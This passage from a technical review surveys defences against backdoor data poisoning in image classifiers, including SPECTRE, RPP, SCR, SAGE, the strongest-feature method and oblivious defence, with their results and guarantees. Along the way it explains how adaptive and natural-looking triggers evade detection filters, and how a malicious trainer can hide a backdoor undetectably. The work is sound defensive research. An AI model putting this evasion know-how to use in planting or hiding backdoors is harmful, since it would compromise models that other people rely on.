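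Results on another network, VGG-16, make it more likely that SPECTRE failed because it filtered the wrong class. The top-direction method, which filters every class, removed 59.3% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch poison, while SPECTRE again removed none of either. Qi and colleagues do not report how SPECTRE performs when given the target class.

The attacks also had limits. Adap-Blend succeeded less often than the ordinary Blend attack (76.5% versus 89.0%), and with 50 poisoned images it worked only 18% of the time. Adap-Patch showed no such weakness at 150 images. Both became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning a strong response to a pattern that appears so often in training.

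An SVM trained with the true labels still found a difference between the poisoned and clean images in the network's representations, although a much smaller one than for the standard attacks. Some of that difference may come from fitting the SVM's boundary to the same images used to measure it. But the top-direction method, which uses no labels, removed 10.0% and 13.3% of the poison, two to three times what random deletion would remove. The experiments therefore show that training does not always produce a separation these filters can find. They do not show whether an attacker who only supplies data could remove the difference completely.

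### Conflicting detection rates

Lin and colleagues report far better results for the top-direction method against attacks with the same names. The table shows the share of poisoned images that the method detected on balanced CIFAR-10 data.

| Experiment | Network | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | ResNet-20 | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Qi and colleagues | MobileNet-V2 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
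| Qi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 53.3% | 59.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | PreActResNet18 | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Changing only the network architecture raised Qi and colleagues' detection rates from about 3% to more than 50%. Lin and colleagues also trained differently, with 100 passes through the data instead of 200 and a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights).

They do not state how many poisoned images they used in this comparison, only that every attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adap-Blend did not reach that rate with 150 images in Qi and colleagues' main tests. Using more poisoned images is one way to reach it, but that would also make the attack easier to detect.

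Lin and colleagues' false-positive rates also suggest that they used more than 150 poisoned images. If 150 images were poisoned and the filter deleted 1.5 times that number, or 225, from each class, it would wrongly remove about 4.3% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues' rate of 4.5% fits this rule, but Lin and colleagues report 6.7% for Adap-Patch and 8.2% for Adap-Blend. Under the same rule, those rates imply about 240 and 290 poisoned images, and the numbers would be higher if they filtered only the target class. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, Adap-Blend lost less than 30% of its poisoned images when there were 200 or fewer, so 290 may have been enough to weaken its concealment.

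This is indirect evidence, because Lin and colleagues may not have applied the rule in either of these ways. In their tests on mildly imbalanced data, the rates fell to 11.7% and 16.1%, close to those of Qi and colleagues. A different network and more poison could plausibly explain the whole gap, but the published details aren't enough to show how much each contributed. Running the top-direction method on PreActResNet18 with 150 poisoned images would help settle this.

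### Judging images by the network's output

Lin and colleagues' own method, RPP, does not need clusters. It adds random noise to each image and measures the largest change in any class's predicted probability, averaged over three noisy copies. It flags images for which this change is very small.

On balanced CIFAR-10, it detected 92.2% of the Adap-Patch poison and 89.0% of the Adap-Blend poison, only slightly more than the top-direction method in the same experiment. It also flagged 6.0% and 10.4% of the clean images. On a training set of 50,000, a 6% rate would remove about 3,000 clean images. Lin and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to weaken RPP's signal. On balanced data, RPP still detected 99.7% and 90.0% of the poison, but it wrongly flagged 15.9% and 6.8% of the clean images.

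RPP has two guarantees, and both have problems. One limits the expected false alarm rate to about 6% with the settings used here, if the images under inspection behave like the trusted calibration images. Several measured rates were well above 6%. A likely reason is that the network has already trained on the images under inspection, which would make its predictions for them unusually stable.

The other guarantee is that RPP detects any poisoned image whose trigger is large enough, but the published proof shows only that the trigger must exceed a certain size for RPP to detect the image. RPP identifies poisoned images by small changes, so proving the guarantee would require an upper limit on the change, but the proof derives a lower one.

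### Comparing images with trusted examples

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, keep the hidden representations but first remove whatever trusted images can explain. For an image with representation h, their method finds the mixture of clean images from the same class that comes closest to it:

minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖², with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1.

Here the hⱼ are the representations of the clean images, and λ discourages the method from relying on only a few of them. The residual is r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ. An unpoisoned image can also have a large residual, because 30 clean images per class can't represent every kind of deer. The method therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. If one class has a much stronger shift than the others, the method scores the images in that class along the direction of the shift and deletes images that score more than about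 2.5 standard deviations above the average for the clean images.

In tests with twelve attacks, including Adap-Blend, the method detected an average of more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on each of three data sets and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. To average that much over the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, it must have detected at least 94% of the poisoned images in each. After retraining, the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average.

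These results are better than RPP's, but most of the tests used poison rates of 1% or 5%. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 or 2,500 images, compared with 150 in Qi and colleagues' main tests, so the concealment may already have been weaker. The method no longer needs poisoned images to form an obvious cluster, but it still needs the network to represent them differently from clean ones.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, replace the suspect network with a separate one. They train it on CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, so that images of the same class get similar representations. They then compare each suspect image with a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. The suspect image's score is the average of those verdicts, weighted toward the most similar images. The attacker's poison doesn't influence the separate network, so the method doesn't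 depend on whether the backdoored model separates clean from poisoned images.

Han and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against attacks that aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. These attacks have no trigger, so they are not backdoors. The method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and at most 5% of the attacks still worked. Against four clean-label backdoor attacks, Han and colleagues report that theirs was the only defence to suppress the attack without discarding too much data. They did not test attacks with false labels, such as trucks labelled "deer".

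### The price of trusted data

RPP and the methods of Yang and Han and their colleagues replace SPECTRE's assumption with the assumption that the defender has some images known to be clean or poisoned. Having such images doesn't guarantee a successful defense. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), which uses the outside image-and-text model CLIP to separate poisoned data, also reports results for four older methods that repair a backdoored network. When these methods were given 5% of the training data as clean examples, Blend backdoors still worked between 32% and 99.8% of the time after the repair.

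Qi and colleagues had similarly mixed results with defences that do not look for clusters. Neural Cleanse, followed by training the network to ignore the suspected trigger, reduced the success rate of Adap-Patch to 2.2% but left Adap-Blend at 72.4%. Another method, which uses a clean data set to train the backdoor out of the network, reduced Adap-Patch to 19.5% and Adap-Blend to 9.5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points.

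Verifying that images are clean is also difficult. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had altered features but correct labels. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than a random baseline. If 0.3% of a training set is poisoned, 100 images drawn from it at random will include at least one poisoned image about 26% of the time. With 300 images, the number Yang and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, this rises to about 59%.

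## Whether poisoned examples can be told from natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that no detector can single it out without making assumptions about the data or the attack. This challenges the filters described so far, which all treat poisoned examples as different in kind from the rest of the data.

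### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that returns 1 for images that have some property and 0 for the rest. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains the attacker's pixel", so every trigger is a feature by definition. Any arbitrary collection of images also defines a feature, though they note that in practice one would allow only some class of valid features. Because the definition is so broad, it establishes little by itself, and the more important question is whether triggers can resemble the features that real photographs have.

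To show that a backdoor trigger can look like a natural feature, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed a network trained on these images towards "cat". They also found that an attacker sometimes doesn't need to poison the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 images towards "deer".

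The tennis ball is weaker evidence than the hats. Nobody altered the training set, so there are no poisoned examples to find, and a picture with a tennis ball arguably belongs in that class anyway. The hats are a real case of poisoning, with correct labels and a trigger that could occur naturally. A person might still notice that someone had pasted them in, though Khaddaj and colleagues expect that careful editing or an image generator could prevent this.

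The argument also relies on the fact that no known description of natural images is comparable to the bell curve that robust statistics assumes. But SPECTRE only needs a trained network's representations to roughly follow a bell curve in the directions it keeps.

### What the argument proves

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples and do not state it as a theorem. The reasoning about the deer in snow makes the claim precise, because it applies to complete files as well as to representations. An attacker may have added hats to 150 cats, or the pictures may have come from someone who likes to dress up cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a detector that looks only at the files will give the same answer in both, so it must be wrong in one of them.

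Detection is impossible for a defender who knows nothing else, but a defender who knows how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs can tell which history is more likely. The argument therefore shows that detection needs assumptions, but leaves open whether reasonable ones are available and how often they hold.

Human judgement provides one such assumption when the labels are wrong, as with the trucks labelled "deer". It doesn't help with the hat examples, where the labels are correct and only the attacker's intention is wrong.

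Provenance, the record of where each example came from, could help show whether the cats in hats are an attack. Khaddaj and colleagues consider only the images and labels, but a defender may also know who supplied them. If all 150 cats in hats came from one unknown account and no cat from a trusted source wore a hat, an attack would be more likely. It would not be certain, because a harmless enthusiast would also upload from one account. Provenance is most useful if the defender trusts some of the sources, which again raises the problem of verifying trusted data.

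The main families of defence make different assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), one of the defences in the table, looks for groups of examples where training on one group does not help the network classify the others. Another defence trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so each poisoned example can change only one vote.

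| Assumption | Example of a defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents poisoned and clean examples differently | SPECTRE | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses a larger but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | ISPL | The attacker uses correct labels |
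| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Voting | Good accuracy also depends on rare features |

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They reason that a successful attack needs a strong trigger. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the attacker's trigger.

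To define strength, they start with the support of a feature φ, which is the set Φ of training examples that have it. They then train many networks on random subsets of the data and measure each network's margin on an example z, which is the network's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned image of a truck labelled "deer" has a high margin if the network has learned the backdoor.

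The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples in Φ when the training subset contains exactly k examples from Φ, not counting the one under test. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Adding a few pictures of a rare dog breed to the training set quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while adding a few more pictures with grass in them changes very little. In a test attack, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. The margin of the poisoned images rose steadily as the training subsets included more of them, while the margin of clean images stayed the same.

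The formal assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some gap δ, than every other feature with the same number of examples, p. If each training subset contains half the data, the strengths are compared at k = p/2. Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that g must rise from a low value at k = 0 to a high one at k = p, so the trigger's strength must be large somewhere in between. That is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the strength is large at p/2.

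The claim about stronger natural features is also debatable. A defender who deletes the images of a rare dog breed and keeps the ones with the attacker's pixel loses useful data and still has a model that the attacker controls.

### Finding the strongest feature

A defender cannot measure the strength of every possible feature directly. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which approximate the average margin on z by a sum of weights, one for each example in the training subset. The weight w_z[i] estimates how much including example i raises the margin on z. They show that the strength of a feature is then approximately

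s ≈ average over z in Φ of (mean of w_z over Φ − mean of w_z over all other examples).

A strong feature is therefore a group of examples that support one another much more than the rest of the data supports them. The algorithm looks for such groups as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, and fit the weights.
2. Choose a group size, start with a random group of that size, and swap examples in and out as long as this increases the group's total mutual support.
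3. Repeat step 2 from 1,000 random starts for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120.
4. Score each example by how often it ends up in a final group, with less weight for larger groups.
5. Delete the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

The search is a heuristic because finding the best group exactly is NP-hard. Training took about a day on 16 GPUs, even though each network needed only 40 seconds. SPECTRE needs a single trial network.

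The guarantee is that the exact solution, the best group of size p, is the set of poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature and the datamodels are accurate enough. The accuracy condition is very demanding because the poisoned set must be stronger than every other set of the same size, including one in which a single clean image replaces a poisoned one. If the poisoned images affect only one another, that replacement lowers the set's strength by a fraction of only about 2/p. For 750 poisoned images, working through the proof with this gap limits the typical error to about one ten-thousandth of the effect of adding one poisoned image. A linear approximation to a neural network is very unlikely to be that accurate. (The published condition is stricter by a factor of p, because the proof compares a gap in averages with an error in sums.) However, a defender can tolerate a few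 mistakes, so the experiments are more informative about the method than the guarantee is.

### Results and a comparison with SPECTRE

Khaddaj and colleagues ran eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer residual network. The table shows the attack success rate after each defence. They left SPECTRE's entries blank for two attacks.

| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | Top direction | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
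|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 87.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | – | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 55.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | – | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 46.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
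| 7. Clean-label, no distortion | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| 8. Clean-label, no distortion | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 44.1% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method reduced every attack to below 4%. ISPL did slightly better in the first six attacks and much worse in the last two. ISPL lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the new method lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points, probably because it deletes so many images.

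SPECTRE performed surprisingly poorly. It made no real difference in the first attack, although Khaddaj and colleagues used its inventors' published code. The attack used a poisoning ratio of 1.5%, which is 750 images or about 13% of the target class, while SPECTRE's original experiments used at most 500 images. The larger amount of poison is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since more poison usually leaves a clearer signature.

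SPECTRE may also have filtered the wrong class, as it seems to have in some of the tests by Qi and colleagues. Clean accuracy hardly changed after SPECTRE but fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points after the top-direction method, which suggests that the top-direction method deleted many more images. Khaddaj and colleagues do not report how many images each filter removed or from which classes, so the cause is unclear.

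The strongest-feature assumption failed in the second attack, which had 2,500 poisoned images. Half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, and the networks learned the backdoor so well from these that one more made no difference, so the backdoor's strength was essentially zero. Even when Khaddaj and colleagues computed the strength using the true set of poisoned images, the AUROC was only 0.61.

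Switching to subsets with 30% of the data, which contained about 750 poisoned images, raised the AUROC to 0.99. The result in the table uses this setting. However, the problem was discovered by looking at the strength of a trigger that was already known. A real defender, who wouldn't know the trigger, would have to try several subset sizes and train many thousands of networks for each.

The assumption can also fail if a natural feature is stronger than a weak backdoor. Every data set has a strongest feature, so the method would delete 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 even if none were poisoned. None of the eight experiments tested clean data or the hats.

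### A guarantee for SPECTRE

Wang, Hayase, Fanti and Oh prove in *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* that SPECTRE removes most of the poison if the representations satisfy two assumptions. The clean and the poisoned representations must each follow a Gaussian distribution, and after whitening with the clean covariance, the poison must vary less than the clean data in every direction. Let ξ < 1 be the largest variance of the whitened poison, and ρ the distance between the two means in clean standard deviations.

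The theorem applies to small poison fractions ε and any chosen exponent m. If

ρ ≥ c · √(log(1/ε) + ξ)

and there are enough examples, then with probability at least 9/10 the poison fraction after filtering is at most c′ · ε^m, where c and c′ depend only on m. With m = 3 and c′ = 1, a poison fraction of 5% would fall to 0.0125%.

The required distance grows very slowly as the poison becomes rarer, because the robust covariance estimate becomes more accurate. The estimate's error is of order ε log(1/ε), and the poison adds a variance of about ερ² along the line between the means. The factor ε cancels when the two are compared, so the signature stands out if ρ² is well above log(1/ε). When the poison fraction falls from 10% to 0.1%, √log(1/ε) grows by a factor of only 1.7, while the distance in Tran and colleagues' lemma grows tenfold.

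The proof first uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result on eigenvectors, to show that the top direction of the whitened data lies close to the line between the means. The filter then deletes everything beyond a cut-off along that direction. At ε = 5%, with unlimited data and the exact direction, the cut-off is about 1.8 to 2.2 standard deviations from the clean mean. If the poison lies 4 standard deviations from that mean, less than 4% of it survives.

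Wang and colleagues also construct a case in which the filter fails if it whitens with the ordinary covariance or skips whitening altogether. The theorem therefore supports SPECTRE's central idea, but several of its conditions are far from practice:

- The number of examples must be of order d²/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. For 20 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is 3.2 million, ignoring constants.
- The proof scores examples along the top direction only (α = ∞), while SPECTRE uses α = 4.
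- The poison must vary less than the clean data, but in one of Hayase and colleagues' pixel attacks it varied a great deal in many directions.
- The theorem takes the separation between the two groups as given and does not show that training produces it.

The theorem also limits only how much poison remains. To show that the network does not learn the backdoor, Wang and colleagues add a result about early stopping, which means ending training before the network has fitted every example. The result applies to a two-layer network with very many units, trained on data that form tight, well-separated clusters, when the trigger is too small to move an image from one cluster to another. If at most 1/(4(L − 1)) of all the data is poisoned, where L is the number of classes, the network with high probability labels triggered inputs correctly. For ten classes, the limit is 2.8%.

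### Filtering contributors

Wang and colleagues designed their defence for federated learning, in which a server trains a model using updates from many clients that keep their own data. The server cannot inspect the images, but it can identify which client sent each update. Each client sends the server the average representation of its images with the target label, and the server uses SPECTRE to reject suspicious clients.

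On its own, this fails if training runs long enough, because a few malicious updates get past the filter in each round and their effect accumulates. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. In tests where 3% of the clients were malicious, every existing defence they tried eventually failed to block the backdoor, although SPECTRE lasted the longest.

Their solution, shadow learning, trains two models. The backbone model learns from all the clients and acquires the backdoor. The shadow model learns only from clients that pass the filter, and its training stops early. When the backbone predicts the target class, the shadow model's prediction replaces it. Otherwise, the backbone's prediction stands. The table shows attack success rates for a 5×5 black square trigger.

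| Data set | SPECTRE alone, 15% malicious | Shadow learning, 15% malicious | SPECTRE alone, 45% malicious | Shadow learning, 45% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 99.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8% | 1.4% | 90.9% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 7.7% | 84.7% | 22.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 55.2% | 7.2% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

These are large improvements, but the defender in these tests knew the target class and the exact share of malicious clients. In a separate test on EMNIST with 30% malicious clients, the defence still found the target class every time if the defender could rule out at least one of the ten classes. It did somewhat worse when the defender had no information.

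Natural variation can also hide an attack even when the server knows who sent what. In one version of the defence, each client reports a single average over all its images. When Wang and colleagues distributed the EMNIST images among clients at random, the attack succeeded 2.2% of the time with 15% malicious clients. When each client instead held one writer's images, the rate rose to 57%, because honest clients differed so much from one another that the malicious ones no longer stood out. Averaging only the images with the target label reduced the rate to 3.1%.

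### When a model has room for a backdoor

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, argue that whether a learning problem allows a backdoor depends on how much a classifier can memorise without changing its behaviour on ordinary data. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every natural image. A linear classifier can give that pixel any weight without affecting its accuracy, so an attacker can teach it that a bright corner means "deer". If the natural data filled the whole input space, two linear classifiers that agreed on all of it would be practically identical, so an attacker could not add a backdoor.

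A classifier's memorization capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, all outside the natural data, to which it can assign any combination of labels while remaining correct on natural data. For a given family of triggers, an attacker can succeed if and only if this capacity is above zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows more generally that a capacity of at least k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with a different trigger.

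In Manoj and Blum's linear example, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the classifier and the desired success rate, but not on the amount of clean data. The poison fraction can therefore be arbitrarily small, which agrees with the results for language models. If the model has enough spare dimensions, even a trigger in a random direction works.

Detection becomes possible if the defender knows something about the clean data. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean classes with a known margin γ, and the trigger moves each example by at most γ. If the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no classifier can separate the labelled classes with that margin. The defender then knows that something is wrong, but not which examples caused it.

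Manoj and Blum also show that, under certain assumptions, finding the poisoned examples and learning a model without the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems. For instance, if the poisoned examples have wrong labels, a defender could use a model without the backdoor to find them. The model would ignore the trigger and classify the poisoned trucks as trucks, so their training labels would differ from its predictions.

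In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has to judge a single input. An attacker chooses a function f and then receives a random input x*, the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function f* that gives a different answer at x* but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

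The trigger must be random for the defender to have a chance. Suppose f could be any function that returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the f that returns 1 at x*, then move the 1 to another random input to get f*. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 at a random input and 0 at an unrelated one. The two histories of the cats in hats have the same kind of symmetry.

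With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)), where Θ hides constant factors. VC is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The defender draws m random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the answer for the suspicious input. If most predictions made this way disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

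The defence works if the sample size m is much larger than the VC dimension, so that the predictions are accurate, but much smaller than 1/ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs altered, so that the sample probably misses the altered inputs. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε of one in a million, the defender can use m = 10,000, which keeps both the prediction error and the chance of sampling an altered input at about 1%. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers them only when altered inputs are extremely rare. Defence is harder still with limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all functions that small circuits can compute.

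### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) and other papers prove that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects the finished model. A malicious trainer is a different threat from an attacker who only supplies training data. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove even a trainer's hidden backdoor without detecting it.

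Their idea comes from methods for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, y − u, and then the sum of those two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

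Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a model that is accurate on average but may misbehave on inputs of the attacker's choice. They call a defence secure if its output is essentially the same as that of a clean model defined independently of the suspect one. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a few random samples, but has to assume that the true labels follow a simple pattern, so this approach also depends on an assumption about natural data.

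One of their methods works when the true labels are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a clean prediction for an input x*, the defender draws a random line through x* and picks two points on it so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. The defender extrapolates linearly from the model's predictions at these points to x*, repeats this many times, and takes the median. The attacker may have corrupted the model at and around x*, but can't corrupt it over most of the region without ruining its accuracy.

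The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors. The method guarantees an error of at most δ on every input only if the model's error is no more than δ/(20n) on most inputs, which is δ/20,000 for 1,000 variables. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, an improved version magnifies errors less and ensures that the attacker can't bias the average prediction in either direction. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow rapidly with the degree.

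Another method produces a complete clean model. It applies to functions whose inputs are each +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and the method requires every non-zero weight in the true function to be at least some size τ. This covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. If the suspect model's average squared difference from the true function is less than τ²/4, no weight can differ by more than τ/2. The defender can therefore find the products with non-zero weights in the true function by selecting those whose weights in the suspect model are larger than τ/2. The defender then estimates these weights again from fresh data, so the resulting model does not depend on the attacker's choices.

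Neither method applies to the trucks labelled "deer". There is no reason to think the label "deer" is close to a linear function of the pixels or to a shallow decision tree, and photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images. The method that produces a complete model also needs fresh labelled examples that the attacker has not altered, and SPECTRE's defender has none.
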